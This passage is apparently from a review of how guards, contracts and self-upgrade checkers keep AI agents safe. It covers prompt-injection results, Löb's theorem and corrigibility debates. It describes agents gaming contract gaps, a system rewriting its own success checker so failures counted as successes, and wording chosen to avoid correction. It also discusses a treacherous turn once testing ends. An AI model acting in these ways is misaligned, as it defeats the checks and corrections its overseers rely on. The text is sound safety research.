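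Ciliberto and colleagues therefore require anyone who adds a record to show that it stays true while each existing tool runs and while all of them wait. The developer could make the record a statement about the past, which later events can't make false. Otherwise, the proof needs either a commitment from the hotel to hold the room until a certain date or a model that includes cancellations.

Outside services can change after a developer has proved coverage. *ToolContractGate* (2026) addresses tools whose interface, access requirements or declared side effects change after an operator has approved them by name. It checks each request against a contract for a particular version of the tool. This can catch a request that uses an obsolete version, or one that cites the contract for creating a support ticket but tries to close one. The check could still miss a side effect that the tool's provider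 never declared.

Ciliberto and colleagues provide computer-checked proofs in Lean but leave practical evaluation to later work, so it is not yet clear how often agents can find the required proofs in time or how much work it takes to write suitable contracts. The paper also covers only one agent working under one contract.

### Checking tool calls as they happen

Xiao and colleagues take a simpler approach with ContrAgent, which they have tested more widely. Developers write contracts about the sequence of tool calls, such as "no refund before approval, and no refund above $42", and the agent supplies no proofs. ContrAgent compiles each contract into a finite automaton that follows the run step by step. If the agent has approval but requests a $50 refund, ContrAgent blocks the call before it runs and sends the agent the reason.

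For liveness properties, such as "every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation", ContrAgent waits until the session is about to end. It then reminds the agent of any missing confirmation and records a failure if none follows.

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, which has customer service tasks in seven fields, such as banking and healthcare. Some tasks ask for things that the written procedure permits, and others for things that it forbids. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, the average results were:

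| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 percent | 32 percent |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64 percent | 94 percent |
| Second language model judges each call | 24 percent | 98 percent |
| ContrAgent | 90 percent | 98 percent |

They then switched to a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and kept the same contracts. With the procedure in the prompt, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell from 94 to 45 percent. With ContrAgent it stayed at 98 percent, although the agent completed fewer permitted tasks, 68 percent instead of 90. This is good evidence that a guard can keep its effect when the model changes, whereas a prompt works only as well as the model follows it.

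The contracts did less well on recorded runs. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe runs by 23 models, the contracts caught 75.1 percent of them. Giving ContrAgent perfect information about whether the main action had succeeded raised this only to 75.4 percent. They attribute the remaining misses to gaps in what the contracts cover. The automata worked correctly, but the contracts didn't include the rules that these runs broke.

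The contracts also reduced prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. In replays of GPT-4o runs on the AgentDojo benchmark, the share of successful attacks fell from 47.7 to 11.1 percent, with almost no loss of ordinary performance. However, the contracts used each task's reference solution to determine which recipients were legitimate, and a real deployment would need another source for that information.

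Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82 percent involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only distracted the agent from its task, and others made it include the attacker's text in its reply. In the other 18 percent, the agent made a harmful call with arguments that were legitimate in themselves.

### Harm within the rules

An enforced contract protects people only from what its clauses rule out. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. An agent could prove that every booking satisfies the contract and still arrange a useless trip. They suggest using other AI agents to search for such cases and show them to the parties before signing, but haven't tested whether this works.

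Some clauses need a judgement that no formula can express, such as whether a hotel suits a family. The parties can agree on a particular model and prompt to make that judgement, and the Airlock then treats the recorded verdict as binding. But a hotel could write its description to get a favourable verdict. The family might still dislike the hotel, even though a proof that it has a rating of 8 would be correct.

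Upgrades could make these gaps more important. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that an agent optimising within the clauses pushes hardest where the clauses differ from what the parties intended. A weak planner might never discover that it can satisfy a contract by buying cheap goods that don't work, while a stronger one might discover it quickly. The guard would enforce the same property for both planners, but the owner would be worse off with the stronger one.

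Errors about the world can have similar effects. If a refund tool's contract specifies one payment but the tool sometimes pays twice, a call that loses money will be approved even though its proof is correct. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their numerical limits depend on the surrounding software reporting events faithfully. An agent could exceed a limit of two transfers if the software failed to report one of them.

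Guards also leave some risks uncovered. If an outside company runs the agent's model, that company receives whatever the agent sends it, which may include confidential documents, even if every tool call carries a valid proof. Ciliberto and colleagues say the parties must decide whether the company is an acceptable recipient. Xiao and colleagues state that ContrAgent enforces only what tool calls reveal, and that harmful free-form text needs a separate check. Banerjee and colleagues note that their specifications don't limit computing time or the number of model calls, so a new agent could meet its specification while using much more of both. None of these guards compares different possible runs, so a planner could still reveal a secret through the order of its purchases.

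A contract may harm people who are not parties to it. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that reliable commitments can help agents collude or make threats more credible. For example, the Airlock would enforce a price-fixing agreement just as it would a travel booking. The researchers suggest that some contracts should need extra approval or disclosure, but they leave open who should decide.

For assumptions that nobody can prove, they recommend that the parties record who is responsible for each one, what evidence supports it, and what happens if it fails. For example, a mismatch between the payment records and the provider's statements might trigger a refund from reserved funds. The record also helps when something changes. If the payment provider revises its rules about who may submit instructions, the parties can find the proofs that relied on the old rules and review them before the agent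 makes another payment.

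## Systems that approve their own upgrades

The sixth premise of the upgrade argument is that the checker and the contracts stay trustworthy as the system changes. A guard with a fixed contract satisfies this premise because it never changes. But a slow or overly strict checker can delay or block improvements to every other module, so developers may eventually want to improve the checker too, or let the system improve it.

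### How errors add up over many upgrades

If the first version of a system has a property, and every accepted upgrade preserves it, then by induction every version has it. If the checker that approves upgrades never makes mistakes, this holds for any number of upgrades.

A fallible checker weakens the conclusion with every upgrade. Suppose that each of 1,000 upgrades has a 0.1 percent chance of being a bad one that the checker wrongly accepts, independently of the others. The probability of at least one such mistake is

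1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

One remedy is to demand more certainty from each new check. If upgrade k may go wrong with probability at most 0.01/(k(k + 1)), the allowances for n upgrades add up to 0.01 × (1 − 1/(n + 1)). The chance that at least one upgrade goes wrong therefore stays below 1 percent, however many upgrades there are and whether or not the errors are independent. The allowance is 0.5 percent for the first upgrade and about one in 100 million for the thousandth.

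The amount of testing this requires grows slowly with the number of upgrades. Suppose the checker runs each new version repeatedly, rejects it after any violation, and aims to exclude versions that violate the property in at least one run in 1,000. The first upgrade then needs about 5,300 runs and the thousandth about 18,400, or three and a half times as many.

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that nothing is searching for the checker's mistakes. A program that proposes upgrades and learns which ones pass may produce more and more that pass by mistake. Each proposal tested is a chance to go wrong, even if it is rejected, so a system that tests five candidates in each of ten rounds has 50 such chances.

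Comparing each version only with the one before it also lets small increases in the violation rate accumulate. If a gate can't detect an increase of 0.1 percentage points, the rate could rise from zero to 10 percent over 100 upgrades, even though no single comparison showed an increase. A fixed limit on the rate for all versions prevents this.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, apply an error allowance to agents that rewrite the software around a fixed language model. Their rule allows a change only if the gain on tasks the agent currently fails outweighs the largest loss it might cause on tasks the agent already handles, after allowing for measurement error. If the error probabilities of all the steps add up to at most β, the agent's average score has risen by at least the sum of the gains guaranteed at each step, with probability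 at least 1 − β. The steps need not be independent, but the guarantee covers only the average score, which can rise while the agent breaks a rule more often on a few rare tasks.

Strict gates also reject useful changes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews two simulated robot studies with conflicting results. In one, accepting every update led to better learning than using either of two statistical gates, a cautious one that accepted no updates and a less cautious one that accepted 31.6 percent. In the other, accepting every revision made the agent worse within a few rounds, while accepting only revisions that beat the current version raised its success rate from 51 to 67 percent.

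### What a good upgrade implies about the next one

Cai and colleagues prove that a successful first update does not guarantee any later improvement, which matters to a developer who hopes to relax the checks once a system has a good record. Their proof describes two systems that face the same four tasks. Both can solve one task at first, and the same update lets both solve a second. Everything up to this point is identical, including the model, the candidate updates and the test results. The next update then lets one system solve a third task, but no later update improves the other.

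The systems differ only in how their software behaves after a second edit, so no test of the first edit can distinguish them. The theorem is about missed gains rather than harm, but a small change to the example would make the second edit break a task that the agent had already solved. A good track record therefore can't replace the check that the induction requires at every step, though this is no objection to the induction itself.

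### Safe and unsafe updates with the same score

Some mistakes occur because the checker doesn't receive the information it needs. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin et al., 2026) illustrates this with a simple simulated world in which an agent must reach a destination without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. Four candidate updates each earned a task reward of 50 in 5 steps, but two had a safety score of 50 and two had a score of 0. A checker that receives only the reward and the number of steps has to treat all four alike, however carefully its developers tune it. Duan and colleagues found such cases in four of the six simulated worlds they examined.

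For each proposed update, DoppelVet searches for an alternative that would look the same to the existing checker but behaves as differently as possible. It runs both from the same starting state and uses a language model to judge whether the proposed update is riskier than the alternative. It repeats the comparison with the order reversed and averages the scores. If it finds no suitable alternative, it leaves the system unchanged.

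Duan and colleagues took 464 starting programs through ten generations of self-updates, with no monitoring or rollback to repair mistakes:

| How the system accepts updates | Accepted a harmful update | Degraded at some point | Degraded at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing checker only | 47.41 percent | 30.39 percent | 7.76 percent |
| A model judges each update alone | 19.40 percent | 10.78 percent | 4.74 percent |
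| Four model critics judge each update alone | 12.72 percent | 6.68 percent | 3.88 percent |
| DoppelVet | 0.86 percent | 0.43 percent | 0 percent |

DoppelVet also kept 89.58 percent of the opportunities for safe updates, so it did not achieve this by rejecting nearly everything. But the 0.86 percent represents four programs in only ten generations. If that rate continued, about 58 percent of programs would accept a harmful update within 1,000 generations.

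The benefit was smaller in a more realistic test, where the updates were written notes for a customer service agent. Violations fell from 40 to 34 in 176 conversations. Comparison also adds little when the judge is already strong. In the simulated worlds, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.994 out of 1 at distinguishing harmful from safe updates without comparison, and 0.996 with it. Duan and colleagues caution that preferring one update to another does not show that either is safe, since both may be harmful.

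### When the checker changes too

In all these experiments, the method of checking stayed the same. If the method changes, errors in it can spread through later versions. Luo and colleagues describe a simulated robot that saved its own program for recognising success. Of the 699 later attempts that the program counted as successes, 91 percent were failures. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6 percent, compared with 15.5 and 23.6 percent in two similar runs without the program.

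When a system's score rises, the system may have improved or the checker may have become more lenient. Gong and colleagues suggest keeping old versions of the system and the checker to tell which has changed. Scoring one saved system with the old and new checkers reveals a change in the checker, and scoring successive systems with one fixed checker reveals a change in the system. But a fixed checker may miss new kinds of failure, so developers need to add tests and keep running the old ones.

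Another possibility is to require proof that each change, including any change to the checker, is an improvement. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself. The machine begins with axioms that describe its hardware, initial code, environment, and a measure of success called utility. One part works on the current task while another searches for proofs. The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving that rewriting now has higher expected utility than continuing to search, which might lead to a better rewrite.

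The proof searcher can itself be rewritten under the same rule. The design is a theoretical ideal because useful proofs of this kind are extremely hard to find and depend on the axioms being true. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent system that lets coding agents modify themselves, evaluates each candidate with tests instead of proofs.

### The Löbian obstacle

Rewriting the checker also raises a logical problem. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered an agent that acts only on proofs and wants to build a successor that does the same. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that such an agent would trust its successors if it could prove that all their conclusions are true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, limits when the agent can prove this.

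Let T be a theory that includes ordinary arithmetic. Write T ⊢ X for "T proves X", and □X for the statement, expressed within arithmetic, that T proves X. The theorem, as *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) formulates it, is:

If T ⊢ (□X → X), then T ⊢ X.

In other words, T can prove "if I prove X, then X is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists three conditions behind the theorem:

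- If T ⊢ X, then T ⊢ □X.
- T ⊢ □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y).
- T ⊢ □X → □□X.

The proof also needs a statement ψ that refers to itself. Arithmetic can express one that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then X", so that T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → X). Now suppose that T ⊢ (□X → X). Each of the following is then provable in T:

1. □ψ → (□□ψ → □X), by applying the first two conditions to the definition of ψ.
2. □ψ → □X, because □ψ implies □□ψ by the third condition.
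3. □ψ → X, because □X implies X by assumption.
4. ψ, because line 3 is exactly what ψ means.
5. □ψ, by applying the first condition to line 4.
6. X, from lines 3 and 5.

Let S(u) mean "upgrade u meets its contract". Suppose the current checker accepts u only if T proves S(u), and someone proposes a faster checker that also relies on T. Before the new checker can be installed, the current one requires a proof in T that any upgrade the new checker accepts will meet its contract. T can prove from the new checker's code that if the new checker accepts u, then T proves S(u), written □S(u). To conclude S(u), T must also prove □S(u) → S(u), but by Löb's theorem it can do so only if it already proves S(u). If T proved this implication for every possible u, it would therefore prove that every upgrade meets its contract, even for upgrades that do not.

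A system that approves its own upgrades faces the Löbian obstacle. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

A checker can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. A sequence of such theories can be built from a starting theory T₀, where each new theory is the previous one plus every statement of the form "if the previous theory proves X, then X". A checker that uses T₁₀ can approve one that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten replacements, the checker uses T₀ and can't approve another successor by this method. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that consistency matters for the agents in such a sequence because an agent with an inconsistent theory could "prove" that any action achieves its goal.

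### Ways around the obstacle

A finite number of theories might be enough in practice. Developers who expect to replace the checker at most 1,000 times could begin with T₁₀₀₀, although they would have to accept its extra assumptions from the start. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove that each finite set of its own axioms is consistent. Every proof uses only finitely many axioms, so a checker limited to a well-chosen finite set might be able to prove everything it needs to. But it couldn't use those axioms to approve a successor that relies on the same set.

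According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue the sequence of agents forever. In both, every agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a chosen level. *Paradoxes of rational agency* also considers letting the second agent think but not act. For a program that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

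Other researchers have changed the kind of reasoning the agent uses. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and presents two logics that avoid this. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers estimators that weigh arguments without requiring proof, and suggests that one of these could plausibly trust itself. But at the time, nobody understood such an estimator clearly enough to test the idea.

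Overcoming the obstacle would not be enough to make self-improvement safe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder problem, where the successor must be more intelligent than the agent that builds it and still be trustworthy. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that the obstacle concerns logical systems, while recent AI progress has come from statistical learning. Proofs about the physical world depend on uncertain assumptions, so they may be no more reliable than statistical estimates. This is a fair objection to expecting certainty about the world, but statistical checkers have a related weakness. If a model approves a new judge that shares its blind spots, their agreement is poor evidence that the new judge is reliable.

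### Why ordinary upgrades avoid the obstacle

The Löbian obstacle doesn't apply when the checker stays fixed and only the other modules change. To approve a new price estimator for the purchasing assistant, the checker needs a proof that no real price exceeds its estimate by more than 5 percent. This is a statement about the estimator, not about the theory T, so T doesn't have to prove its own soundness. The same checker can approve a thousand estimators without moving to a weaker theory. The developers' confidence in T comes from outside the system and stays the same.

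Replacing the checker need not cause trouble if the new one uses the same logic, T. Developers can ask for a proof that the new checker accepts an upgrade only when T proves that the upgrade meets its contract. This may well be provable in T, because it is an ordinary fact about the checker's code. People who already trust T can then trust the new checker as much as the old one. The obstacle appears when the system must prove in T that everything the new checker accepts is actually safe, or when the new checker uses a stronger logic. A modular system can therefore improve a great deal, and even get a faster checker, while people remain responsible for the underlying logic.

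### Rules that hold at every release

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a practical version of a fixed checker for an agent system called Antahkarana. Developers write the tests for a new capability before building it, and rerun all earlier tests at every release. Rules called standing invariants must hold throughout. The most important is that no action reaches the outside world without a single-use token, which a control program issues after approving that action.

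A checker explores all 291 reachable states of a simplified model of this process. Soni also runs the checker on deliberately broken models to show that it can detect failures. When one of these models let an action bypass the control program, the checker found a four-step sequence in which this happened. Over six further releases, the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563, and the original action-safety invariants held without modification.

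The system can propose changes to its own policy, but only in a format that can't express changes to the gate that reviews them. Changes that make the policy stricter can take effect automatically after passing the tests, but changes that loosen it need a person's approval. In a demonstration, the system lowered its threshold for notifying someone from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59. A later version of the gate also covers changes in capability. In one experiment, a small model's accuracy rose from 20 to 70 percent, and the gate rejected a candidate that only increased the model's stated confidence.

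Soni acknowledges that the results come from his own test suite and that the exhaustive check covers a small model of the coordination logic, not the learned parts. The invariants may have survived six releases largely because those releases did not change the coordination logic.

Letting a system make its own policy stricter is also not always safe. A stricter rule may block an action that another module relies on. For example, the purchasing assistant's planner might stay within its limit of 100 by cancelling duplicate orders before the shop charges for them. A new rule against cancellations would be stricter but could cause the assistant to overspend. A long series of stricter rules could also leave the assistant refusing every item on the list, which would keep it within its limit but make it useless.

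### Losing the ability to learn from correction

A system can pass every test of its present behaviour and still become harder to correct. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) call a self-modifying agent teachable if it can still learn from new human information after any permitted series of changes. They argue that optimising for performance can undermine teachability, a conflict they call the utility-learning tension. An agent that isn't deliberately resisting correction might still drop concepts that don't help with its current tasks, give less weight to human feedback, or start rejecting changes that would make it easier to correct.

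Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small classifier trained on artificial data. One version stopped training at a fixed limit and the other continued. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7 and 91.5 percent, but the gap between errors on test data and on training data was nearly twice as large in the version that continued. Both versions then received the same correction, which raised accuracy by 0.50 percentage points in the version that had stopped and 0.44 in the other. That difference of 0.06 points is weak evidence, because the reported variation around each figure was more than 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues present the study as a toy example and do not claim it shows that advanced systems behave this way.

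Developers of a modular system can replace a module that no longer learns, but this is harder if the module also helps decide which upgrades the system accepts. Wang and colleagues propose a second gate that applies a fixed set of corrections to each new version and rejects the version if they have too little effect. The module's contract would then guarantee that it can learn from correction.

### Why safety evidence expires

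Evidence about a module applies to the tested version under the test conditions. Luo and colleagues give the example of a robot whose developers update the scale it uses to represent movements. A safety limit written for the old scale and left unchanged may now allow a different movement. They recommend recording which versions each check covered and marking the check as out of date when any of them changes.

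Test data can also expire. Cai and colleagues require fresh data after each accepted update because the old data records the previous agent's failures, and the new agent may fail on other tasks. The old results also helped to select the new agent, so they are likely to make it look better than it is.

Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes the Composable Assurance Framework to automate these records. Each safety claim names and describes a property and gives the measurement method, result, evidence and test conditions. The evidence includes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the tested file that changes if the file does. The claims form a graph of dependencies. When a dataset or model changes, the framework rechecks everything that depends on it and keeps the other results.

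Rules determine how to combine claims. In Zhao's main example, a chatbot's knowledge base has 8,000 documents and an accuracy of 95 percent. A developer adds 2,000 documents from a source that is 80 percent accurate, and the framework calculates a new accuracy of

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

This rule is correct for an average, but another of Zhao's rules could give false assurance. When two models vote, the rule assigns the pair the lower of their robustness scores, so models that withstand 80 and 60 percent of attacks get a combined score of 60 percent. But if the pair succeeds only when both models are right, and no attack defeats both, the pair withstands only 40 percent. A rule for combining safety claims therefore needs a proof that it is correct, just as contracts need a proof that together they imply the system-wide property.

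The framework also collects evidence after release. In Zhao's example, the chatbot's factual error rate rises from 2 to 5 percent, and the system automatically restores the previous version. But the rate probably rises because users have begun to ask about different topics, and the previous version may do no better on those.

A dependency graph can't track dependencies that nobody has recorded. If a planner has learned to compensate for an estimator that is always 4 percent too low, the graph won't show that a more accurate estimator affects the planner. When the dependencies are known, contracts can reduce rechecking. Evidence that a particular planner and estimator worked well together no longer applies when either one changes, but a proof based only on their contracts still holds as long as new versions meet those contracts.

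### Who may change the acceptance rule

Researchers who study very different systems agree that a system should not be able to weaken the rule that judges its own upgrades. Gong and colleagues recommend that changes to a checker need approval from an authority that the proposed change can't modify or replace. Soni and Wang and colleagues likewise put the gate that approves upgrades outside the agent's control. Luo and colleagues describe two robot systems with this separation: one does not allow its updater to weaken the acceptance rule, and the other gives its coding agents safety and verification services that they can use but not edit. Luo and colleagues infer the need for this separation from past failures, and note that nobody has yet tested it over several generations of a robot that revises how it learns.

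This arrangement is practical if the checker changes much less often than the other modules. A team might let the checker approve 1,000 module upgrades and personally review the two replacements of the checker itself. The team would have more to review if every new capability needed new tests, as in Soni's system, which added 441 tests over six releases. Adding a test can only make the gate stricter, so a mistaken test is more likely to block a good upgrade than to admit a bad one.

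It is often unclear whether a change makes a checker stricter or looser. This is easy to tell for a numerical threshold, but a new language model acting as judge will probably accept some upgrades the old one would have rejected and reject others it would have accepted. Even if the new judge is more accurate overall, the change loosens the rule for some upgrades, so under Soni's principle it should need a person's approval.

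## Whether alignment and corrigibility carry over from parts to whole

The fifth premise of the upgrade argument, adequacy, is that developers preserve the property people want. The purchasing assistant's owner wants more than a total below 100. An aligned assistant would also buy what the owner had in mind. A corrigible one would accept correction, for example by stopping when the owner objects. If developers could write alignment or corrigibility as a contract, upgrades could preserve it the way they preserve the spending limit.

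### Can a contract describe accepting correction?

Part of corrigibility is easy to write as a contract. "After a stop command, the assistant places no more orders" is a formal safety property, because any violation would be a specific order placed after the command. A guard on the payment tool could enforce it for every future planner.

But an assistant can obey every command and still avoid correction. Suppose its contract allows any accurate description of an order, and the old planner chose its wording at random. A new planner always picks the accurate wording least likely to make the owner object. The old planner could have sent any of these messages, so the new one is a valid refinement, yet the owner now corrects the assistant less often. A checker would have to compare many runs to detect this, so this part of corrigibility is a hyperproperty, like secrecy, and the replacement theorem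 does not protect it.

*Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes corrigibility as the problem of getting a successor agent to allow, or even help with, changes to itself when it has an incentive not to, because it is less likely to achieve its current goals if people replace them. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution* recalls that researchers expected to need more theory before anyone could specify the property. *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* proposes that a thing is corrigible to the extent that it is useful to think of it as a tool. This definition may capture what people want, but a checker could not apply it to a trace.

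Alignment is even harder to write down. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that developers would need a well-defined mathematical function that scores every output, or every resulting state of the world. No concise set of rules has done this well for morality. The researcher thinks the best current plans instead defer to people, either to their later judgement or to a guess about what they would want after more thought. But a system that aims for a favourable later judgement might get one more easily by influencing the judge than by doing good work. For example, a planner scored on the owner's satisfaction next month could buy a poor chair and send the owner persuasive messages about it.

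### Behaviour in situations that never occur

Corrigibility also depends on what an assistant would do if someone tried to correct it, even if nobody ever does. A contract can cover this, because a module's traces include its responses to inputs that nobody ever sends. But it is hard to check, because two assistants could behave identically in every actual run even though only one would have stopped when told to.

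The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) illustrates the problem with a simplified case. Someone needs a program that only ever prints 1, because printing 0 would be a catastrophe. They can run the program but can't understand its code. One short line of code can print 1 for 9^(9^9) steps, a number with about 370 million digits, and then print 0. To be certain that a random program of a given length is safe, they would have to run it for as long as the slowest-failing program of that length takes to print 0. This time grows faster than any computable function of the length, so no general method can calculate when it is safe to stop testing.

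This is a worst case, and trained models are not random programs. In the example, a guard that let only 1 through would solve the problem. The result matters more for properties that no guard can check, especially if a model can tell when it is being tested. Such a model might behave well only until it detects that testing is over, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Developers could repeatedly simulate the end of testing to see what the model does. But ordinary tests measure average performance, and a treacherous turn is an error that happens when it will do the most damage.

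ARC hopes to use the model's parameters to estimate the risk without waiting for a bad output to appear. The method must never assume that untested cases resemble tested ones. For example, to estimate how many numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, ARC's method would start from a rough argument that about half do, then use each test to correct only the tested number's contribution to the estimate. Ordinary sampling would instead assume that the untested numbers are similar to the tested ones.

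ARC has an estimator of this kind that outperforms sampling for one simple type of neural network, on average over randomly chosen parameters. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and the researcher says ARC does not yet fully understand how to account for that structure in even one non-trivial case. Most cryptographers also believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing practical beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore plans to watch models during training, but a developer who upgrades a module by installing another company's finished model cannot do that.

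### Wentworth's argument from transistors

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that if nobody can check alignment in a whole system, checking it in small parts does not work in general. He understands how a transistor switches current on and off, how to wire transistors into a processor and memory, how to write machine code for the processor, and how to write a compiler for a language such as Python. He can also program and train a neural network in Python. He therefore understands every low-level piece of a neural network and how the pieces connect, but not what is happening inside a trained one. In this example, interpretability (being understandable to people) does not carry over from the parts to the whole.

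He makes the same argument about tools. A transistor doesn't model its users, try to trick them or try to preserve itself. But if AI agents are possible at all, engineers can build them from transistors and wires. So a system made entirely of tools isn't necessarily a tool itself.

Wentworth concedes that alignment and corrigibility might carry over better from parts to whole if the parts are very capable agents. If each agent wants the whole organisation to be aligned and can model the others well enough to predict the effects of its own actions, it can choose actions that keep the whole aligned. The argument fails when the agents are too limited to understand the whole, as people in large organisations often are, because so much of the necessary knowledge is specialised or local.

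Smaller parts are easier to check, but the proof about how they combine must then establish more. Someone could supervise every logic gate while a program ran and confirm that no gate did anything suspicious, but this would do almost nothing to stop the program from behaving maliciously. Wentworth sees the same weakness in plans to have ten thousand researchers each interpret one small circuit of a neural network, or to divide a problem into tiny tasks and oversee each one.

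The argument shows that a whole can lack a property that every part has, but not that this usually happens. The transistor example also omits the important fact that most of what people don't understand about a trained network is in its parameters, which were set by training rather than designed by an engineer. An engineer who designs each part for a purpose starts with more knowledge of the whole.

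One commenter replied that people who favour dividing problems up believe only that engineers can choose to combine understandable pieces into an understandable system, not that such pieces always form one. The commenter's examples were semiconductor factories, the Linux kernel with its tens of millions of lines of code, and military operations involving millions of people. The commenter considered this more an engineering problem than a research problem, and thought the real danger was that equally powerful systems that nobody understands may be easier to build. Another commenter doubted that people understand these examples well enough to give solid guarantees. Developers keep finding security flaws in the Linux kernel, which supports that doubt.

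In another reply, a commenter argued that a network of aligned components is more likely to be aligned if it is small, or if its interfaces are good and allow few strange interactions. The commenter suggested that people who are optimistic about large networks of human-like agents must think language is a good interface. Wentworth agreed with this account of the dispute but was surprised that anyone would think so, because language seemed to him obviously leaky and lossy. He thought people usually agree on what a word such as "tree" means, and that they more often fail to express what they want, as when a client can't explain a request to a seller. The purchasing assistant's planner and estimator avoid this problem by exchanging only item names and prices, but the owner still has to tell the planner what to buy.

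The whole system may be aligned or corrigible even if its parts are not. Guards rely on this possibility, but nobody knows what a guard for alignment would check.

ARC's researcher, analysing neural networks, reaches a conclusion similar to Wentworth's. A single neuron can't be deceptive, so analysing neurons one at a time would miss deception, which lies in how they interact. The pieces must also be unable to cause harm together. One way to make this precise is to require that each piece be simple and independent of the others. The two modules that leaked a secret by publishing r and s ⊕ r were simple but not independent, because both used the same random number, r.

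### Amplification as an induction on alignment

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, proposed a method of building powerful AI that depends on alignment surviving composition again and again. It starts with a person, H, and a simple agent, A₀. In the amplification step, H works with many copies of A₀, divides a hard question into easier ones, and combines their answers. In the distillation step, developers train a single faster agent, A₁, to do what this team does. H then works with copies of A₁, and so on:

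Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

With ten copies in each team, A₆ approximates an organisation that has a million copies of A₀ at the bottom. If A₀ is aligned and both steps preserve alignment, every later agent is aligned by induction. Both steps must work, because even a perfectly aligned team doesn't help if the agent trained to imitate it learns something else. The upgrade argument has the same form, except that each step must preserve a contract instead of alignment.

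Christiano hopes that combining aligned parts can produce an aligned system, though he does not claim that it does so automatically. He thinks misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, such as training that rewards a result regardless of how the system gets it. His plan is to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing any, and repeat. To check a new agent, he wants a more capable overseer with access to the agent's internal reasoning. The amplified team can do this because it should be more capable than the agent it trains. He also wants methods that find or exclude rare failures. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports that he was optimistic about verification, interpretability and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model fail.

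OpenAI tested an early version on five toy algorithmic tasks. In one, the system had to find the shortest path between two points on a graph, and its only training signal came from small steps such as combining two paths into a longer one. The tasks represented cases in which a person can combine the pieces of a solution but can't produce the whole answer. They tested whether ability can grow this way, but none gave the system an opportunity to be misaligned in any interesting sense.

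Yudkowsky objected that an aligned part can apply its values only to what it understands. His example was a huge organisation of people who each work for one day, know little mathematics and pass notes to one another. If the organisation somehow invents an advanced optimisation algorithm, no member will understand the algorithm or be able to tell whether the organisation is using it for good or ill, so the members' good intentions cannot influence the result. Christiano agreed that the parts could end up running a harmful optimisation process without recognising it, and that amplification works only if ability can grow without such a process. He thought they disagreed about how far people can divide up thinking, and wanted experiments on simple tasks to settle the question.

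In *ALBA*, named after an earlier version of Christiano's proposal, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong objects to the induction on the grounds that "aligned" has no meaning separate from what an agent is able to do. A measure of human happiness might be accurate in all ordinary circumstances, but a more capable agent could create circumstances in which it is not. An agent may also behave well only because it lacks power or hasn't thought of certain plans. Suppose an AI uses one watt of power and each upgrade multiplies this by ten. The first few upgrades seem harmless, but after ten it uses 10 gigawatts, as much as several large power stations produce. Each version does much the same as the previous one, but at some point its power use starts to matter.

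In Armstrong's account, Christiano replied with a stronger definition. An aligned agent takes no misaligned actions and also judges its successors in a way that preserves alignment, including their ability to judge their own successors. This makes the induction valid, but much of the difficulty moves to the first step, because A₀ must already meet the stronger definition. A contract for the spending limit avoids this problem because "at most 100" means the same thing however capable the planner is.

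### Parts with goals of their own

Christiano's plan has to keep harmful optimisation out of every part, and Demski and Garrabrant explain why it might arise. Their term "subsystem alignment" means ensuring that an agent's parts do not work against one another or against the whole. An agent has to divide a difficult problem into subgoals, and a part may pursue its subgoal at the expense of the overall goal. For example, a system for building houses might create a part that designs stairs. If that part optimises only the stairs, it could use up space that the bedrooms need.

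Developers give the parts of a system simpler goals or scores because tying each subgoal to the main goal would defeat the purpose of dividing the work. In a house-building system, a part that built stairs only as they contribute to the house would have to understand everything about the house, which would make it a second house-building system. But when a part has a simpler goal, it is hard to ask it to do a task without in effect asking it to convince the rest of the system that it has done the task.

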